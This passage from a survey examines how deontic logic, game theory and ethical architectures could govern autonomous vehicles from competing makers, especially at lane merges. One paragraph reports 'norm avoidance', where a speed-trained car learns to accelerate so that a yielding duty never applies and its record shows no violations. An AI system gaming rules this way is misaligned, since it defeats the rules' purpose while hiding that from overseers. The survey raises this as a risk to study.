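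These times are weak evidence of how long checking would take in traffic, because each new aircraft would multiply the number of states, whereas each new obstacle only adds a piece to one aircraft's path. The six queries also concern only what can happen, such as whether the aircraft can eventually take off or ever reaches a certain distance. Because the forbidden transitions are deleted, the model can't represent violations. Ghosh and Smith leave models with several aircraft, and models with uncertainty, to future work.

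### Theorem provers

A theorem prover determines whether one obligation follows from others in every model, rather than whether a particular car has it, and does so without listing states. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) provides a proof-search procedure for logics of several agents' choices and obligations. The procedure checks for loops, which lets it decide whether a formula is valid. It covers choices at a single moment, but not duties that extend over time. Older systems include KED, a 1994 prover for standard deontic logic, and a version of conditional deontic logic for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

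A prover can find results like the absurd duty of a sliding car to make everybody else give way. That duty follows from the wording of the first right-of-way rule, regardless of the number of cars or the weights they use. But a designer needs a model checker to determine whether a given car's weights produce the right-of-way duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect deployed systems to use both tools. A prover on board could keep track of which duties still apply as the situation changes.

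## Whose values the vehicles use and where the ethical reasoning sits

A model checker finds the duties that follow from a set of values, but somebody has to supply the values. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work, all the cars share a single value function. That doesn't suit competing companies, because each wants its own passengers to arrive first.

### Two fleets at a merge

Suppose cars from two fleets, A and B, keep meeting where two lanes become one. Each car can yield or press on. If both press on, they brake late and lose time, but they don't crash. The first number in each cell is the value for A's passengers and the second is the value for B's:

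| | B yields | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

By A's own values, pressing on is better whether B yields (4 rather than 3) or presses on (2 rather than 1), so A ought to press on. The same is true of B by B's own values. If both do what they ought to do, each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had yielded. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

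Now let the value of a history be the sum of the two numbers. It is 6 if both cars yield, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. Yielding then dominates for each car (6 against 5 if the other yields, 5 against 4 if it doesn't), so each ought to yield. This reverses every duty, though the cars, their options and the definition of duty are unchanged.

One response is to state whose interest a duty serves, as Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga do in *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*. In A's interest, A ought to press on, but in the joint interest of A and B, A ought to yield, and it can't do both. Their logic rules out such conflicts when there is one group and one set of interests, but not when there are two groups or two sets of interests.

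In the same line of work, Turrini, Parent and colleagues ask what a player in a game ought to do once someone has already violated a duty. If B presses on at the merge when it ought to yield, then under the sum A still ought to yield, because the total is 5 if A yields and 4 if it doesn't. A fleet that follows the sum therefore gets 1 every time it meets a fleet that follows its own values, while the other fleet gets 4.

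The companies' choice of value function thus has the same payoffs as the merge. If both program the sum of the values, each gets 3, and if both program their own values, each gets 2. A company that cares only about its customers does better by programming its own values, whatever its competitor does. Unless something binds both companies, they face the same dilemma in designing the vehicles that the vehicles faced on the road.

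There is an ethical argument for using the sum. According to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), someone who believes that a state such as happiness has ultimate value must regard that belief as equally valid for everybody, and must pursue happiness in a way that any rational agent would choose. For an autonomous car, that person is the software designer. A designer who values short journeys for A's passengers then has no basis for ignoring B's. But the argument doesn't protect A against a designer who ignores it.

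Adding up values also requires a common unit. Suppose B's maker multiplies all of B's values by ten. The sum is now 41 if only B presses on, 33 if both yield, 22 if both press on and 14 if only A presses on. A still ought to yield, but B now ought to press on, so B's maker has gained priority for B by exaggerating its values.

A car could also count the other fleet's passengers for less than its own. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes work that treats merging as a game among drivers whose preferences range from altruistic to selfish, and reports that suitable preferences can improve both safety and traffic flow. In the table above, A ought to yield if it gives B's values more than half the weight of its own, and press on if it gives them less. Two makers who chose weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore give their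 cars opposite duties, even though they hardly disagree in principle.

Engineers outside deontic logic also assume shared values. *TGLD* (2025), a method for deciding when to change lanes at a motorway entrance, treats automated vehicles as fully cooperative with one another and applies partial cooperation, based on trust, only to human drivers. This is reasonable within one fleet, but an automated car from another fleet may deserve no more trust than a human driver.

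### Agreeing on values before acting

Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, start with agents that have different utilities and try to reconcile them. They argue that agents can resolve a conflict of interests only if a shared system of values makes their utilities comparable. Each agent predicts an action's consequences independently, but a common scale determines how good each consequence is. B's maker could then no longer multiply B's utilities by ten, but it could still exaggerate how long B would have to wait.

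In an example from Kampik and colleagues, two cars, A and B, reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. A needs 20 time units to get through and B needs 10. If A goes first, A's utility is 1 and B's is 0.8. If B goes first, A's is 0.9 and B's is 1. Waiting forever is worth 0 to both, and a crash is infinitely bad. Kampik and colleagues multiply the utilities instead of adding them, to discourage unequal outcomes. The product is 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A should wait.

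The cars must also use the comparison of utilities in the same way. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each car acts on its own favourite outcome if everybody would find it acceptable. At the bottleneck, if the rules of acceptability allow either car to go first, both drive and crash. The final version solves this problem by considering only outcomes from which neither car would gain by changing its action alone, and picking the one with the highest product. If the products tie, the cars take the first outcome in a fixed order, which works like a traffic convention as long as every maker uses the same order.

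At the merge of fleets A and B, though, this final version gives a poor result. Both cars press on, because that is the only outcome in which neither would gain by changing its choice alone. An intermediate version, which Kampik and colleagues call lazy, would yield, because it falls back on the best joint outcome when pursuing individual favourites would leave it worse off. The final version would yield only if the shared values marked pressing on as unacceptable, which amounts to a traffic rule.

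### Planning among cars with other ethical settings

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, keep a car's own goals separate from its ethics. The car maximises the value of its own task, but only among policies that satisfy a moral principle. The moral community is the set of agents whose welfare the principle has to take into account, and the car carries a model of their situations and values. Each principle has a tolerance, which determines how far the car may depart from it:

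- **Act utilitarianism.** The total expected value for the community must be within the tolerance of the highest total the car could achieve.
- **The Golden Rule.** The car must not reduce any member's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- **The veil of ignorance.** The car's own prospects must not differ by more than the tolerance from those of any car in the same situation, ignoring certain hidden facts, such as which lane it is in.

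They tested the principles in a simulated merge with two cars in each lane, where every car loses one point for each time step it waits. A car with the right of way can let another in or continue. Without a moral principle, it always continues. The table gives the tolerances that lead to each behaviour, leaving aside policies that choose at random:

| Principle | No policy exists | Always lets others in | Depends on the situation | Always continues |
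|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 and above |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 and above |
| Veil of ignorance (lane hidden) | below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |

With a tolerance of 1, a utilitarian car always lets others in, a Golden Rule car never does, and a car behind the veil of ignorance has no policy. A tolerance of 1 isn't equally strict for all three, because the utilitarian tolerance applies to a total and the others apply to individual cars. Even so, if three makers each adopted a different one of these respectable ethical theories, their cars would behave very differently at the same merge.

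Nashed and colleagues see an advantage in principles that sometimes allow no policy, because engineers may then ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. This is true in the laboratory, but a car on the road without a policy is an obstacle. Act utilitarianism always yields a policy, though it sets no limit on the harm that policy may do to the car's own passengers.

Defining the community explicitly makes designers name everybody who counts, so they are less likely to forget cyclists or road workers, although the simulation includes only motorists. The disadvantage is that the car must know how its moves affect everybody named. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the car's model of these effects with uniform guesses, the car always continued under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, at any tolerance, so a badly informed ethical car can behave just like a selfish one.

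Cars from different makers would have particular trouble modelling each other's values. In the simulation, one planner models all the vehicles with identical decision models, so the vehicles never negotiate and a utilitarian car never meets a Golden Rule car. On a real road, car A would need car B's values to fill in its model, and B's maker may keep them private. Joint planning would be more accurate, but Nashed and colleagues consider it too demanding in most cases. A more modest arrangement would be for the cars to exchange their intended manoeuvres but not their values, since A doesn't need B's reasons for continuing if it receives B's intention in time.

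### A veto, a choice of plans, or an arbiter

Makers also have to decide which part of the vehicle does the ethical reasoning. Dennis and Fisher compare several existing systems. The earliest is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. It intercepts a proposed action, translates the evidence about the situation into logical statements, and blocks the action if it would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet.

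A governor is a separate module, so a maker could add one to an existing car and check it without analysing the rest of the software. But a governor that only vetoes actions can't provide a better one. If it blocks both merging and stopping, something else has to decide what the car does.

Ethan avoids this by putting the ethics inside plan selection, so the agent always takes the least bad plan available. Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol went further with their "consequence engine", which simulates each of a robot's options along with the likely movements of people and other robots nearby. It can make the robot abandon its task to intercept a person heading for danger, which a veto could not do.

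The quality of the choice still depends on the list of options. The first consequence engine evaluated every possible action on a coarse grid. A later one, on a more complex robot, evaluated only a few options supplied by the ordinary control system. Dennis and Fisher point out that this control system was already making ethical decisions implicitly by selecting those options. A car's planner would do the same if it never proposed letting another vehicle merge.

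Dennis and Fisher propose an arbiter that receives evidence from several reasoners, each specialised in one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. At a merge, one reasoner might estimate the risk of a collision, and the design's "politeness reasoner" might assess whether pushing in would be rude. The arbiter weighs this evidence by explicit rules and returns its decision to the driving system.

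This division lets engineers verify the arbiter's rules separately from the accuracy of the evidence, and it makes decisions easier to explain afterwards. It also adds more components that can respond late or give wrong results. An arbiter at a merge must either wait for the slowest reasoner or decide without it. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve any of the practical problems they identify, and they had not yet implemented it.

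*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, proposes a separate ethical agent for cars at road junctions. It is weaker than a governor because the agent driving the car may refuse its recommendations or ask for others. The safety of road users and of passengers each scores 10, and obeying the traffic rules scores 9. If a pedestrian hurries across while the car has a green light, the ethical agent therefore recommends braking. If there is also a car close behind, two plans tie at 10 and the ethical agent tells a human to take over, but a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat.

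If every car follows the same rules, it matters little to B which of these designs A has, because B only sees what A does. The design matters more when a manoeuvre fails. A car with a governor may stop, a car that selects among plans tries the next one, and a car with an arbiter may look for further evidence. B sees A hesitate but can't tell which of these will follow. The makers could keep their own architectures if they agreed on what a car does after abandoning a merge, such as staying behind the line until the other car has passed.

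A single ethical agent could also advise all the cars at a junction. Alves and colleagues plan to extend their design this way, but leave open how to resolve conflicts between its recommendations to different cars. Another problem is that the cars are free to refuse, and a plan for two cars is of little use if one can drop out without telling the other.

### Written norms and learned ones

Experts can write a vehicle's norms, or the vehicle can learn them by observing drivers. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) finds that written norms are transparent and allow further deductions, but work poorly in large, uncertain environments. Learned behaviour adapts better, but nobody can be sure exactly what the system has learned.

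An experiment in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) shows what each source contributes. Standard deontic logic takes as given a relation that links each situation to its acceptable successors, but here a neural network learns it. The setting is a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light, where the car can stay or advance in each of 384 situations. These differ in the car's position, the light, the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the type of vehicle, and whether an emergency vehicle is present.

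The network learned from 300 simulated drivers who obeyed a norm that it was not given. They entered the crossing only on green, with no emergency vehicle and no pedestrian closer than three metres. Pedestrians in these demonstrations crossed only on red, so about 81 of the 216 situations used in training never occurred in them, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian close by. Sulc also wrote one rule, that a car must never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, and required that at least one move always be permitted. This requirement is axiom D of standard deontic logic.

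| Source of the norms | Flags driving at a pedestrian on the crossing | Flags entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Wrongly flags waiting for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations, with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations, rule and axiom D together | 100% | 29% | 24% |

From the demonstrations alone, the network learned that a green light means go, so it flagged the car that waited for the pedestrian and not the one that drove on. The filter forbade driving on but didn't permit waiting, which left the car with no lawful move. Training with both the rule and axiom D worked best, because axiom D requires that something be permitted, so waiting must be permitted when entering is forbidden. But the network trained this way still missed 71% of the violations at one to two metres, a range the written rule didn't cover,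 and the results varied widely between runs.

The simulated drivers in this experiment never broke the norm. Real drivers sometimes do, and a network that treats everything they do as permitted will learn their bad habits too. Sulc also notes that simpler methods often do as well in such case studies. For example, a lookup table of observed moves was just as good in situations close to those in the data. The advantage of the logical model is that engineers can inspect the learned permissions one by one.

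Fleets that learn in different places will learn different norms. If A's cars learn in a city where drivers let others in and B's learn in one where they don't, A's cars will yield to B's at every merge, though nobody chose this. Written norms avoid the problem only if the makers use the same text. Alcaraz builds on an architecture called Jiminy, which weighs arguments from the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. Two cars with different manufacturers' arguments can reach opposite conclusions about the same merge.

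A learning car may also escape a norm without violating it, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose a written rule gives priority to whichever car is ahead when the lanes meet. A car trained for speed could learn to accelerate beforehand so that the duty to yield never applies to it. Its record would contain no violations. If both fleets learned to do this, their cars would race each other to the merge.

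### A verdict or a degree of compliance

Deontic logic classifies an action as permitted or forbidden. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, measure instead how far an action complies. Each norm i has a score φᵢ, which is zero or positive if the action satisfies the norm and negative if it doesn't. The total deviation is

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ),

where αᵢ is the norm's weight. A filter between the planner and the controls then picks the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² + ηΨ, where u₀ is the planned action and η is the strength of the correction.

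This lets the car distinguish a slight breach from a gross one and correct itself smoothly. Engineers can also add up the deviations over a journey, a total that Batzorig and colleagues call "mechanical guilt". The total would reveal a car that constantly follows a little too closely, even if no single moment looked serious.

The disadvantage is that the car may reduce a violation that it could have avoided entirely. Suppose the planner proposes exceeding the speed limit by 2 metres per second, and the deviation equals the excess. The filter sets the excess to 2 − η/2. With η = 1, the car speeds by 1.5 metres per second, and it keeps to the limit only if η is at least 4. With weights, many small gains can also outweigh a grave violation, which rulebooks prevent by ranking the rules.

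Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents that crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. The agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps without the filter and in 17.9% when it covered only norms for individuals. Adding norms for pairs, such as a minimum distance, reduced this to 3.1%, and adding a penalty for deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The norms for individuals had almost no effect on their own, which fits the logical result that duties of groups don't reduce to duties of their members.

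But Batzorig and colleagues don't specify how the agents should divide responsibility for the pairwise norms. Suppose car A merges in front of car B and leaves too small a gap. If A's maker expects the car behind to widen the gap, and B's maker expects the merging car to do it, neither car will widen it.

Mixing verdicts with degrees is unfair to the vehicles that use verdicts. Suppose the minimum gap is 10 metres. B, which measures degrees, merges 9.5 metres ahead of A because it treats the shortfall as negligible. A, which uses verdicts, treats the same gap as a violation and drops back, so B's small breaches delay A. To prevent this, a shared standard could set a hard safety limit, say 8 metres, and let each maker use degrees only above it.

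### The case against ethical reasoning on board

Each of these choices gives makers another way to differ, and vehicles that act simultaneously need above all to predict one another. That need is the strongest case for keeping explicit ethical reasoning out of the vehicle. A rule about who swerves would have saved the two drivers on the one-lane road, whereas better values would not have helped. In Nashed and colleagues' simulation, a slightly different tolerance could change what a car did, and they concede that it is still hard to predict exactly which policy a principle will produce. Making that prediction from another car would be harder still.

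At the merge, a fixed rule could alternate priority between the two lanes. Each fleet would then get 4 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.5. That is less than the 3 it would get if both always yielded, but more than the 2 it gets when both follow their own values. No company has to reveal its values, and none can gain by exaggerating them. A traffic signal that both cars obey can also assign priority, and it can account for queues that neither car can see.

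Fixed rules are also easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher mention an ethical system for a care robot in which even a fairly simple case study divided the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions, each with its own verdict. There is also a democratic argument that society should settle the ethics in public and in advance, and that the car should carry out the result. Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which Alves and colleagues cite, holds that nobody can program genuine dilemmas over human life in a way that is beyond ethical question, and that technical systems can't replace the judgement of a responsible driver. It also favours an independent public agency.

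The case for fixed rules and external control has limits. A fixed rule needs enforcement, because the car whose turn it is to yield would still do better by its own values to press on. External control needs equipment and a connection, and there was no signal to sort out the three robotaxis in the narrow street in Austin. Rules also contributed when Waymo's cars blocked ambulances there in March, because the cars favoured traffic lights over officers' signals. Somebody could write an exception for that, but no legislature will think of every exception, and an aeroplane that has run out of permitted manoeuvres can't wait for the rules to be amended.

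The argument is therefore convincing for deciding which vehicle goes first, but much less so for emergencies. When vehicles from different makers compete for the same space, a common rule or an external controller should set the order, and no car should recalculate it from its own values. On-board reasoning is justified when following the rules would endanger somebody. But the car should still announce what it is about to do, because the vehicles around it will be planning on the assumption that it follows the rule.
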